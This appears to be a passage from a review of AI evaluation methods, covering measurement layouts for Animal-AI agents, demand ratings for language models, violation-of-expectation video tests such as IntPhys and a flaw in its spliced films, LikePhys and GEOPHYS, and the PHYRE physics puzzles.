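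When Prunty and colleagues estimated the constant separately for each agent, they recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. For the agent's overall level, the correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.98 when all 20 agents shared one constant. Burden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an agent whose ability equals the demand has a chance of success of exactly one half. Their estimates of an agent's overall level therefore depend on that assumption as well as on the agent's results.

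### Sixty-eight competition agents

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition. They used 69 tasks in which the agent only had to find and reach food, and described each task by the size of the food, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind. The navigation scale ran from 0 to 5.3 and the vision scale from 0 to 1.9, to match the distances and sizes in the tasks.

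Agents with similar scores sometimes had very different profiles. The agents ocorcoll-AI and cocel passed 39 and 36 per cent of the tasks, respectively. Ocorcoll-AI's estimated abilities were 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision, while cocel's were 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision. Their developers would presumably need to fix different things, which they could not have learned from the scores alone.

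Some of the profiles are less certain than they appear from their averages. Burden and colleagues compare two other agents, Thursday and MadStorks, whose pass rates were 30 and 28 per cent. They conclude that Thursday navigates much better but loses this advantage because of a strong bias to the right. But in the full results, Thursday's navigation ability is 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.50, and MadStorks's is 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The estimates of bias are similarly uncertain, so the data don't establish this explanation, though it is plausible.

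The noise level helps to identify agents that the layout describes badly. Juohmaru, which passed 54 per cent, failed mainly when the food was small or far away, as the formulas would predict. Sparklemotion passed 36 per cent, but its results had little to do with the food's size or distance. Its noise level was higher, so its estimated abilities are less trustworthy.

To test the predictions, Burden and colleagues held back a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each profile from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score:

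Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted chance of success and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. For agents that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of tasks, the layouts' predictions scored better than using the agent's average pass rate as the prediction for every task.

The average is already an excellent prediction for agents that pass or fail almost everything. The formulas may also make the layout less accurate for the strongest agents. As printed in the paper, with no noise or bias, they give an agent with the highest possible abilities only an 87 per cent chance of reaching the largest and nearest food, because the vision scale stops at 1.9. The competition's winner passed 99 per cent of these tasks.

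Most of the held-back tasks were also variants of arenas used to estimate the profile, because the 69 tasks consisted of 23 arenas with three variants each. Good predictions on these tasks show that the profile describes the agent's behaviour on similar tasks, which is a weaker result than predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

### Thirty synthetic agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so their profiles can't be checked directly. Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams for a further study. One team invented 30 agents by specifying how likely each was to pass each kind of task, then generated the agents' results. The other team knew the tasks but not how the agents worked, and had to describe the agents using a measurement layout.

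The study used 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS, which contains more than 13,000 versions of object-permanence tests for the Animal-AI arena. In the cup tasks, which come from research on primates, food drops behind one of three barriers and the agent must choose a ramp that it cannot climb back up. In the grid tasks, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the chick tasks, which are based on the experiments with newly hatched chicks, food rolls out of sight while the lights are off. Control tasks keep the food visible, and simpler tasks test steering, using ramps and avoiding harmful "lava" zones.

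The layout had seven abilities. A task's demand on object permanence was the time the food stayed hidden multiplied by the number of places it could be, so remembering one of ten places for two seconds was as demanding as remembering one of five for four seconds. The formula also multiplied the object permanence part by the agent's chance of remembering for long enough, because an agent cannot use object permanence without memory. Psychologists usually discuss object permanence as something a subject either has or lacks, so treating it as a quantity was a substantial assumption.

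The team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. The table gives six examples, with the Brier scores of the layout and of the agent's average pass rate on held-back tasks.

| How the agent worked | What the team concluded | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had object permanence but usually failed near lava | Object permanence, trouble with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| Had object permanence but saw small food badly | Object permanence, poor sight | 0.176 | 0.242 |
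| Had object permanence but a poor memory | Poor memory and slightly weak object permanence | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| Usually failed if the food was behind something very green | Slight trouble with lava | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| Found hidden food only in the cup tasks | Weak object permanence, trouble with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |
| Went to where it had last seen the food | Object permanence, no weakness | 0.026 | 0.007 |

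The method was best at finding a single weakness in an otherwise good agent, as long as the layout included a feature for that weakness. The layout had no feature for colour, so the team wrongly attributed the fourth agent's failures to lava. Errors in estimating object permanence averaged 0.28 on a 0-to-1 scale across all 30 agents, but 0.13 across the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

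For the agent that could find hidden food only in the cup tasks, the layout predicted the results almost perfectly but wrongly attributed the failures to platforms. The cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so "fails on platforms" and "fails outside the cup tasks" led to nearly the same predictions. Holding back tasks from the same set would never reveal the mistake, but a cup task with a platform would, because the profile would predict failure and the agent would pass.

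The layout predicted better than the average pass rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Several of the nine it didn't improve on had been built to pass every task with the same probability, so no method can be expected to beat the average for them.

### The fraudsters

The team's most serious mistake was to conclude that two agents had object permanence when they did not. These agents, which Burden and colleagues call fraudsters, went to the place where they had last seen the food. In the cup and grid tasks, the food disappears at its hiding place, so this rule led them straight to it. They passed 99 and 94 per cent of all the tasks.

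Bayes' rule shows why such cases are difficult. To compare two explanations A and B, it multiplies the odds by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

If a fraudster and an agent with object permanence are equally likely to pass every task, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. More cup tasks or a better statistical model wouldn't help, because the results contain no information about which explanation is right.

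A task can show whether an agent has object permanence or just goes to where it last saw the food only if the two would lead to different behavior. The chick tasks do this by turning off the lights while the food is still rolling across the middle of the arena. When the lights come back on, the food is behind a wall at one side, so the place where the agent last saw it is empty. In the version that Burden and colleagues used, an agent that goes to that empty place falls into lava. An agent with object permanence can work out that the food must be behind the wall, particularly if the other side has nowhere to hide it.

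Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that tested object permanence and could expose the fraudsters. The layout also had no feature recording that the food had moved while the agent could not see it. The fraudsters' failures therefore looked like a few random slips by an excellent agent. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight when an agent does well on all the others. The layout could also include the unseen movement as a separate demand. Either remedy requires the tester to anticipate the fraudsters' strategy.

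Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent could pass many of the chick tasks with a different shortcut, going behind the largest wall. That rule fails in the cup tasks, where the three walls are equally wide, and in the grid tasks, which have no walls to hide the food. The tasks are therefore much more informative together than separately. An agent could still pass most of the tasks by using the largest-wall rule whenever the lights had gone out and the last-seen rule otherwise. Adding new kinds of task makes the remaining shortcuts more complicated and less likely, but doesn't rule them all out.

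### Real agents on the object-permanence tasks

Voudouris and colleagues tested real agents on a larger selection of O-PIAAGETS tasks. They trained Dreamer-v3 and PPO, the two learning methods in the 2025 Animal-AI comparison, each on five different selections of tasks. They also tested 30 children aged 4 to 7 and a rule follower with no memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the children, the rule follower and two of the Dreamer-v3 agents passed.

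| Player | Grid, food visible | Grid, food hidden | Chick, food visible | Chick, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Rule follower | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Dreamer 3 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 3 did as well as the children in the grid tasks when the food was visible, but its score fell sharply when the food was hidden. Since it could cross the arena and drop into the right hole, it probably lacked something needed for hidden food, such as object permanence or memory. Dreamer 5 trained the longest and had practised on some of the hidden-food tasks, but it failed whether the food was visible or hidden, so its hidden-food scores provide almost no evidence about object permanence.

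The rule follower passed nearly half the chick tasks with hidden food, although it could not remember the food. It presumably came across the food while moving around walls. An agent that scored 40 per cent on these tasks might therefore seem to have partial object permanence even if it had none.

This study compared matched tasks and did not use a measurement layout. The comparisons were enough to interpret the largest differences. A layout is more useful when an agent passes some tasks of every kind and the tester wants to know which demands determined whether it passed.

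### What a layout costs to build

The analysis needs little computing power, and Burden and colleagues ran all of theirs on a free online service. Building the tasks and the layout takes more effort, because somebody has to know what makes each task difficult, decide how the abilities combine, and record every demand for every task. Burden and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that need only one or two abilities and gradually adding more complicated ones, because estimating many abilities at once requires many results.

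*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement layouts to tasks that somebody else had chosen. The tasks come from a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer games that test whether agents cooperate. The organisers had marked each of the 51 hidden test scenarios for 16 demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

Three of these demands (time pressure, ostracism and choice of partner) always occurred in the same scenarios. An entry that did badly there might have struggled with any of them and, as with the fraudsters, no analysis of the scores could determine which. Tešić and colleagues therefore kept only one of the three labels. They also dropped demands that went with higher scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven demands.

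Their layout estimated how well each entry did when a given demand was present and when no demand was. High-scoring entries did better than the others mainly when cooperation wasn't demanded. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. The contest's winner had used hand-written rules for each game, so Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams gained their lead in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. If so, the contest scores are poor measures of cooperation. The individual profiles are uncertain because many of the demands occurred in only a few scenarios.

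### Rating demands for language models

Written questions have no obvious equivalent to an arena's measurable distances and sizes. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for rating questions from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model, GPT-4o, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which removed most of the expert labour. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

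They then defined a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. On natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62 per cent. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the accuracy, but the ability would stay the same, like the size of the largest maze an agent can solve. A separate program that learned from the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, puts the program's accuracy on new tasks at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

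Related work uses the same ratings for other purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about measuring propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in particular ways. Propensities play a role similar to that of biases in a measurement layout.

Prunty and colleagues combined such ratings with a measurement layout to profile six language models from Google and OpenAI. Two language models rated 19,535 questions, and the researchers discarded two of the 18 abilities because the ratings differed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight because demands that nearly always rise together can't be separated.

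Prunty and colleagues also replaced multiplication with a soft minimum, in which the weakest ability has the most influence but the others still count. The difference is large when a task needs many abilities. An agent with a margin of 1 on each of eight abilities has a 73 per cent chance of success on each. Multiplying the eight chances gives 8 per cent, while the soft minimum of the eight margins is 1, which gives 73 per cent if the constant is zero. They chose how strongly to favour the weakest ability by testing which setting best recovered their simulated agents. Since they used the same formula to simulate the agents and to analyse them, the test doesn't show that real models combine their abilities in this way.

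Object permanence had the lowest average of the eight abilities, at 0.29, and memory for facts had the highest, at 5.59. The gap is hard to interpret, partly because the rating levels are not equivalent across abilities, so a level 3 in one may be much harder than a level 3 in another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to solve this by tying the levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed. The estimate for factual memory is also higher than the level of any question in the set, since none reached level 5.

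The object-permanence estimate also has a construct validity problem. It comes mostly from written questions, and it was the hardest of the eight to separate from the other abilities. A model may lose track of an object in a written puzzle because it has trouble with long descriptions or planning. These questions can't test whether the same model would look behind the right wall in an Animal-AI arena.

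## Impossible videos: does a model expect objects to behave physically?

To show object permanence in Animal-AI, a model must also steer, and in written puzzles it must also read. Violation-of-expectation tests avoid both problems by comparing a model's surprise at matched videos of possible and impossible events. Psychologists developed these tests for infants and have long disagreed about how to interpret the results.

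### What infants' looking time shows

In 1985, the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-old infants with a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge. Once the infants were used to the movement, the experimenters placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the hidden box was still there and expected it to block the screen.

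Critics offered simpler explanations. The impossible event contained more movement, and it repeated the full swing that the infants had watched before the box appeared. Infants may prefer to look at things that move more or that they have seen before, so they could have looked longer even if they weren't thinking about the box. Experimenters can test these explanations with control events, such as the same two swings with the box out of the way. Without such controls, looking time shows that infants treat the two events differently, but not why.

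### Surprise as prediction error

Researchers can't measure a video model's looking time, so they measure its prediction error instead. Much of this work uses V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a family of models from Meta that learn from ordinary, unlabeled videos. An encoder turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training hides some of the patches, and the network learns to predict their representations, rather than their exact pixels, from the remaining patches.

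To test the model, researchers give it the first few frames of a film and have it predict the representations of the frames that follow. The difference between the prediction and the real frames is the error. The model can take in only a short stretch at a time, often 16 frames, so researchers usually slide this window along the film and average the errors. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the surprise score for a pair of films as

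S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average error on each film. A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Only the sign matters, so a difference of 0.0007 counts as much as one of 0.07.

Subtracting one film's prediction error from the other's corrects for the fact that some scenes are harder to predict than others, whether or not anything impossible happens in them. A windy garden produces more error than a bare room, but both films in a pair show the same place, so the error due to the setting should cancel out. The remaining difference reflects the physical violation only if the two films differ in no other way.

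### The principles and the sets of four films

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, test four principles that infants seem to learn early.

| Principle | What a viewer should expect | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects go on existing when out of sight | A ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen falls |
| Immutability | Objects keep their shape and structure | A cube goes behind a screen and a cone comes out |
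| Continuity | Objects move along unbroken paths | A ball disappears in one place and reappears in another |
| Solidity | Objects cannot pass through each other | A ball rolls straight through a brick |

Both this test and the original IntPhys, which Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, arrange their films in sets of four. Each set has two physically possible films. In one, one object goes behind a screen and one is there when the screen falls. In the other, two objects go behind the screen and two are there afterwards. In IntPhys, the two impossible films join the start of each possible film to the end of the other, so that one object becomes two or two become one.

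This arrangement prevents a model from scoring well by responding only to appearance. Suppose a model's error is larger whenever two objects are on the screen. In the pair that starts with one object, the impossible film ends with two, so the model gets the right answer. In the pair that starts with two, the impossible film ends with one, so the model gets it wrong. Its accuracy over both pairs is 50 per cent.

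IntPhys 2 does the same with obstacles. A silver ball rolls down a path and either changes course or carries straight on. The ball must change course if a brick is in the way and carry straight on if there is no brick, so each movement appears once as a possible event and once as an impossible one.

Physical Concepts, which Luis Piloto and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses matched films. It adds directional inertia, the expectation that a moving object will not change direction without a cause. To accompany it, Piloto and colleagues built PLATO, a model that represents a scene as a set of separate objects. Bordes and colleagues class PLATO with methods that rely on built-in knowledge, because it uses masks that mark where each object is. V-JEPA does not use such masks, so PLATO's results provide little evidence about what a general video model learns by itself.

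| | IntPhys | Physical Concepts | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Simple computer graphics | Simple computer graphics | Photorealistic, with a fixed or moving camera |
| Length of a film | 100 frames | 15 frames | About 10 seconds |
| Principles | Permanence, shape constancy, continuity | Persistence, continuity, solidity, unchangeableness, directional inertia | Permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity |
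| V-JEPA's accuracy | 98.3% | About 68% on continuity, under 50% on directional inertia | 53.8% |

The figures for Physical Concepts come from Xu and Cai. The others come from Bordes and colleagues, who used a slightly different version of the model. People correctly judged 96.4 per cent of the videos in the main part of IntPhys 2.

### V-JEPA's near-perfect score and the splice

Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA could tell possible from impossible videos without being trained for the task. Its score on IntPhys seemed to distinguish it from other kinds of model. Bordes and colleagues list scores of 59.4 per cent for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and 56.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video. Garrido and colleagues concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges when a model learns to predict representations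 of natural video.

In November 2026, another team at Meta reported a flaw in the IntPhys films in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Each film contains faint random noise from the graphics software, one or two levels of brightness on a scale of 255, and the noise differs from one possible film to the next. An impossible film joins two possible ones, so its noise changes at the splice, which possible films don't have. The change can come seconds before the screen falls and anything impossible becomes visible.

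They wrote a simple detector to test how much this gives away. It finds the frame where the two films of a pair first differ, measures how much the still background changes there, and picks the film with the larger change as the impossible one. It doesn't represent objects or motion, yet it was right on 99.8 per cent of 6,480 pairs. In the 12 pairs it missed, the films were identical or differed only in the last four frames. The sets of four can't prevent this exploit because they balance only the beginnings and endings, and only the impossible films contain a join.

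Villar-Corrales and colleagues then repaired each impossible film by copying in pixels from the possible one wherever the same pixel in the two films differed by no more than three brightness levels. The noise now continues without a break, and the films differ only in the event. The table gives accuracy before and after the repair, then the repaired results for each principle. The letters L, H, g and G mark the encoder's size, from smallest to largest. AVJ-WM is the team's own model, which learned from videos with sound.

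| Model | Original films | Repaired films | Permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (L) | 70.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 64.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 (H) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 (g) | 64.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 53.9 | 73.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (G) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 81.6 |

The highest scores fell most. V-JEPA 2.1 lost nearly 28 points and AVJ-WM nearly 29, so their original scores came largely from the splice. The models still do better than guessing, which would give between 48.8 and 51.2 per cent on this many pairs. They do best on continuity, while the three versions of V-JEPA 2 are close to chance when an object changes shape. Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not retest the first V-JEPA on the repaired films, so it's unclear how far its score of 98.3 per cent would fall. They suspect that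 the flaw explains the near-perfect scores in general, including their own.

### IntPhys 2 and the models of 2026

IntPhys 2 was already harder than earlier tests. Every violation of physics involves something going out of sight, either behind an object or because the camera turns away. Objects stay hidden for longer, and the scenes have moving shadows and detailed backgrounds. Of the 1,416 videos, 1,012 are in the main set and 344 are in a held-out set whose answers Meta has not released.

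Bordes and colleagues first showed people ten possible videos to get them used to the simulator. Three people then rated each test video from completely implausible to very plausible, and their majority judgement was right on 96.4 per cent of the main set and 92.4 per cent of the held-out set. V-JEPA 2, the best of the models tested, scored 57.5 and 56.4 per cent.

Even 57.5 per cent may overstate the model's ability. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings on a separate set of practice videos and got 53.8 per cent with a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size, which is within the range they give for guessing on 506 pairs. The comparison with people also favours the models, because people judged one video at a time while V-JEPA 2 could compare two. When V-JEPA 2 had to classify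 single videos, its accuracy was even closer to chance.

The results for language models depended on the harness. Gemini samples one frame per second, so it gets about ten frames from a ten-second video, and an object might vanish between two of them. Bordes and colleagues stretched the videos to give the models more frames, but most models did worse. Rewording the question also changed the scores considerably. In a small practice set, each video came in three versions that looked the same to people but differed slightly in compression or in the movement of clouds. Some models gave different answers to the three versions.

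More lifelike training videos did not help much either. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. In their comparison, V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours, scored 52 per cent. Su and colleagues also plotted the surprise frame by frame for two pairs of films. The curves for the possible and impossible films rose and fell almost together, whether the model's final answer was right or wrong, so a correct answer could rest on a tiny difference in average surprise.

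Newer language models do much better. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores from a public dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, where GPT-6 Astra reaches 77.4 per cent on IntPhys 2 and Gemini-4 Argon 74.6 per cent. Both judge one video at a time, as people do. GPT-6 Astra's score is about three fifths of the way from chance to human accuracy, so the near-chance results of 2025 no longer describe the best models. These models answer in words, and may work out that an object is missing by comparing frames. Such reasoning would differ from the automatic expectation that the infant experiments were meant to detect.

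Gemini-4 Argon, one of the same models, still fails a task in IntPhys-X, another test that Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced. In this test, a model has to match a sound to one of two videos, or a video to one of two sounds. In the task Gemini-4 Argon fails, it first learns which sounds go with which movements of three cups, then hears a series of sounds and has to choose the picture showing where a ball has ended up. People got 84.4 per cent right, while Gemini-4 Argon got 50.8 per cent, no better than guessing.

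Its results on materials suggest one reason to be careful with the higher scores. Gemini-4 Argon matched materials to sounds in 79.0 per cent of real recordings but in only 58.5 per cent of computer-generated ones, where the two options differed only in material. People scored above 93 per cent on both. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that the model recognises a familiar object and recalls how it usually sounds.

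### LikePhys: testing video generators

Many video generators work from a written description and do not predict how a given video continues, so they need a different measure. People or a language model can judge whether the physics in the generated videos looks right, but an attractive video may get a good rating despite bad physics. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability a generator assigns to videos it did not make.

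Their method works on diffusion models, which learn to make videos by removing noise. In training, the computer adds random noise ε to a real video, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the result. The average squared mistake is called the denoising loss:

L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x, t)‖²

Here x is the video, t is the amount of noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate. A low loss roughly means that the video is probable according to the model. Yuan and colleagues add the same noise to a possible and an impossible video, at ten strengths, and compare the losses. The model makes an error if its loss on the possible video is at least as high as its loss on the impossible one. Its score is the percentage of pairs with an error, so lower is better and guessing gives 50 per cent.

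They made ten variations of each of 12 kinds of scene, including colliding balls, swinging pendulums, cloth, flowing water and shadows. Within a variation, the camera, lighting and textures stayed the same, and each impossible video contained a single violation, such as a ball bouncing too high. They tested twelve generators. The worst, AnimateDiff, made errors on 60.8 per cent of pairs. The table gives the error rates of the best three.

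| Scene | Hunyuan T2V | Wan2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX1.5 (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21.7 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Falling droplet | 40.0 | 15.0 | 21.7 |
| Waving cloth | 77.1 | 34.3 | 22.9 |
| River | 68.0 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Average of all 12 scenes | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

The averages are only slightly better than guessing, but individual results vary widely. Wan2.1 is right about most pendulums and droplets. Hunyuan is wrong about waving cloth so often that it can't be guessing, so something must lead it to rate the impossible videos as more probable. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible motion is visually simpler than real motion and therefore easier to model. If so, the error rate depends on both the model's grasp of physics and the visual complexity of each video. Keeping the lighting and textures the same doesn't remove the difference in complexity, because the violation of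 physics can itself make a video simpler.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate reflects the physics of the videos it generates. They had people rate the physics in 120 videos from each model, then compared the ranking from those ratings with the ranking by error rate. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.44, meaning that the rankings agreed on which of two models was better about 72 per cent of the time. The best of three automatic judges that watched the generated videos reached 0.39. The error rate had almost no correlation with how attractive the videos were, so it seems to measure something other than visual quality.

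The method needs the model's own estimate of the noise, which companies do not release for closed generators such as Google's Veo. The ranking therefore covers only open models, and outsiders can't test the leading commercial ones this way.

### Detecting a violation without expecting anything

A good score on these tests may not require expectations about objects at all. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used networks trained only on still images, which had never learned to predict a video. Each frame of a film becomes a point z in the network's space of representations, and the film as a whole becomes a path. They measured how uneven the path is. One measure is its acceleration:

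a = z(t+2) − 2·z(t+1) + z(t)

A path's unevenness is zero if the path continues in a straight line at a steady pace, and large if the path suddenly turns or speeds up. The film with the more uneven path counts as the impossible one.

On the LikePhys pairs, four such networks were right between 77.6 and 80.8 per cent of the time, while the best video generator was right 56.4 per cent of the time. The 77.6 per cent result came from the first stage of a network called VOneNet, which is a set of edge filters. Training never changes these filters, so they can't have learned how objects behave. They pick out many impossible films because the picture changes more abruptly in them.

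Internò and colleagues say that their score correlates with plausibility and is not a model of physics. It cannot distinguish a film from the same film run backwards, because both follow the same path. A comparison with recordings of brain activity suggests another limitation. When one object goes behind a screen and two come out, the network's signal and a human brain signal linked to the number of objects in memory are both higher than in the matched possible event. But while the objects are hidden, the brain signal stays up and the network's falls almost to zero. The network reacts to the extra object when it appears but does not seem to keep track of anything behind the screen.

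On IntPhys 2, the individual networks scored between 58.8 and 61.7 per cent, slightly above V-JEPA 2. Internò and colleagues also report a surprisingly high 93.3 per cent for a combination that uses the answer from whichever of the four is most confident. If the networks made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 98 per cent of pairs, so the combination would have to pick a correct network almost every time there was one. The individual scores are a safer guide to what the method can do.

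### Measuring surprise where the violation happens

If a model responds to the violation, its error should be larger where and when the impossible event becomes visible. The usual score averages over the whole picture and most of the video, so a difference anywhere can decide the answer. Xu and Cai therefore measured surprise only at the place and time of the violation. They cite similar findings with infants. In one study, eye-tracking showed that infants looked differently at particular parts of a surprising scene, even though their total looking time showed no difference.

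Xu and Cai first find the frame where the object in the impossible video begins to differ from the object in the possible one. From that frame on, they mark every area that the object covers in one video but not the other. This includes places where an object wrongly appears and places where one is missing. V-JEPA divides a video into small patches that each span two frames, so Xu and Cai average the error over only the patches that overlap the marked area.

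They applied this to 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, with a V-JEPA model they had trained on videos from children's head cameras. They used an early checkpoint, from training step 10,000 of 83,250.

| | Right locally | Wrong locally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right globally | 47 | 19 | 66 |
| Wrong globally | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| Total | 71 | 79 | 150 |

The global score was right on 66 pairs. In 19 of these, or 29 per cent, the model's surprise at the violation itself was no higher for the impossible film, so the right answer came from elsewhere in the picture. In one such pair, the global score was only 0.0007, while the local score was −0.03. The opposite happened in another pair, where the local score was a clear 0.07 but differences in the rest of the picture lowered the global score to −0.02.

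The 29 per cent figure comes from one weak model and may not apply to others. Guessing would get about 75 of the 150 pairs right, and both measures scored below that. Many of the 66 correct answers were probably luck, and there is no reason to expect lucky answers to come from the right place. A model that got nearly every pair right might show much better agreement.

However, the two measures can agree even when the model doesn't understand physics. They agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs before any training, about 59 per cent after 12,000 steps, and about 89 per cent again by the end of training. Accuracy on Physical Concepts was still close to 50 per cent at that point.

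Measuring locally does not always raise accuracy. On continuity, V-JEPA's first version improved from about 68 to 73 per cent, but the model that Su and colleagues trained fell from about 80 to 54 per cent. Its high global score must have come largely from outside the marked area. On directional inertia, all four models that Xu and Cai tested stayed below 50 per cent by both measures. In some pairs, the error at the violation was larger for the possible film, perhaps because a moving object appeared there only in that film. A moving object is harder to predict than an empty floor, and this difference affects a local score more than a global one.

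A low local score can also understate a model's ability. Xu and Cai found that the larger models' surprise often spread beyond the marked patches. Since the network combines information from across the picture, part of its response to a missing ball could appear in neighboring patches. The local score is therefore most useful alongside the global one. It might also have revealed the flaw in IntPhys sooner, because the change of noise affected the background as well as the object.

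### From noticing to acting

A model can respond to a violation of physics and still be unable to use physics to act. To act, it has to predict what each possible action would change and then choose between them. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict video by training on more than a million hours of footage, but this did not teach it what its own actions would do. Meta had to train an additional predictor on recordings of a robot and its actions before the model could plan a robot's movements. That training used less than 62 hours of video, so the first stage may have supplied much of what the robot needed.

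Su and colleagues suspect that acting may also be necessary for learning physics. Children can connect what they see with how they move and handle things. A child's head camera records what the child sees, but not the child's intentions or the feeling of movement. Their experiment does not settle the question, because 472 hours is far less than a child sees and they did not train a comparison model with the actions included.

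Villar-Corrales and colleagues also tested whether AVJ-WM, the model that did best on the repaired IntPhys films, could navigate. They trained it further on recorded walks through simulated houses, then had it find its way to a place shown in a picture. The model predicted what it would see after various series of moves, and a planner chose the series whose predicted final view looked most like the picture. It reached 92.0 per cent of goals about two seconds away, but only 1.7 per cent of those five to ten metres away in other rooms. When the researchers gave the planner the true distances instead of the model's estimates, it reached 46.5 per cent of these farther goals. Much of the failure therefore came from the model's poor estimates of how far each series of moves would leave it from the goal.

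The same model scored 49.0 per cent on IntPhys 2, so a system can reliably reach nearby goals while failing a test of hidden objects. But walking to a visible spot requires little knowledge of how objects fall, collide or hide one another. Puzzles in which the player has to place or throw an object to produce a particular result test the use of intuitive physics more directly.

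## Physics puzzles: PHYRE, Virtual Tools and Angry Birds

A physics puzzle gives the player one or a few simple actions, such as dropping a ball into a scene, and the simulated physics determines everything after that. To choose well, the player has to work out what the action will cause, which requires more than showing surprise at an impossible event. The player also has much less to control than in an Animal-AI arena, where an agent that understands the task may still fail because it steers badly.

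*Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto et al., 2021) distinguishes strategy from dexterity. A snooker player has to plan where the white ball should go and then hit it accurately enough to get it there. When the shot misses, an observer can't easily tell whether the plan or the stroke was at fault. A puzzle with a single action doesn't require the player to steer, but the action may still have to be very precise.

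### PHYRE: placing a ball

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) presents puzzles set in a two-dimensional simulated world of balls, bars and jars. In each puzzle, the agent must get two specified objects, such as a green ball and a blue wall, to touch for at least three seconds. The agent sees a picture of the scene and adds one red ball, choosing its size and position. The simulator then runs until the goal is reached or time runs out, and the agent cannot intervene. If the attempt fails, the agent can see the result and try again from the same starting scene, up to 100 times. In a harder version, the agent must place two balls at the same time.

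The score, called AUCCESS, rewards solving puzzles in few attempts:

AUCCESS = Σ w(k) · s(k) / Σ w(k), with w(k) = log(k + 1) − log(k)

Here s(k) is the share of puzzles the agent has solved within k attempts, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. For a single puzzle solved at attempt n, most of the logarithms cancel and the score is 1 − log(n) / log(101). Solving it at the first attempt gives a score of 1.00, at the second 0.85, at the tenth 0.50 and at the fiftieth 0.15. Needing a second attempt therefore lowers the score by about as much as the difference between succeeding at the fiftieth attempt and never succeeding.

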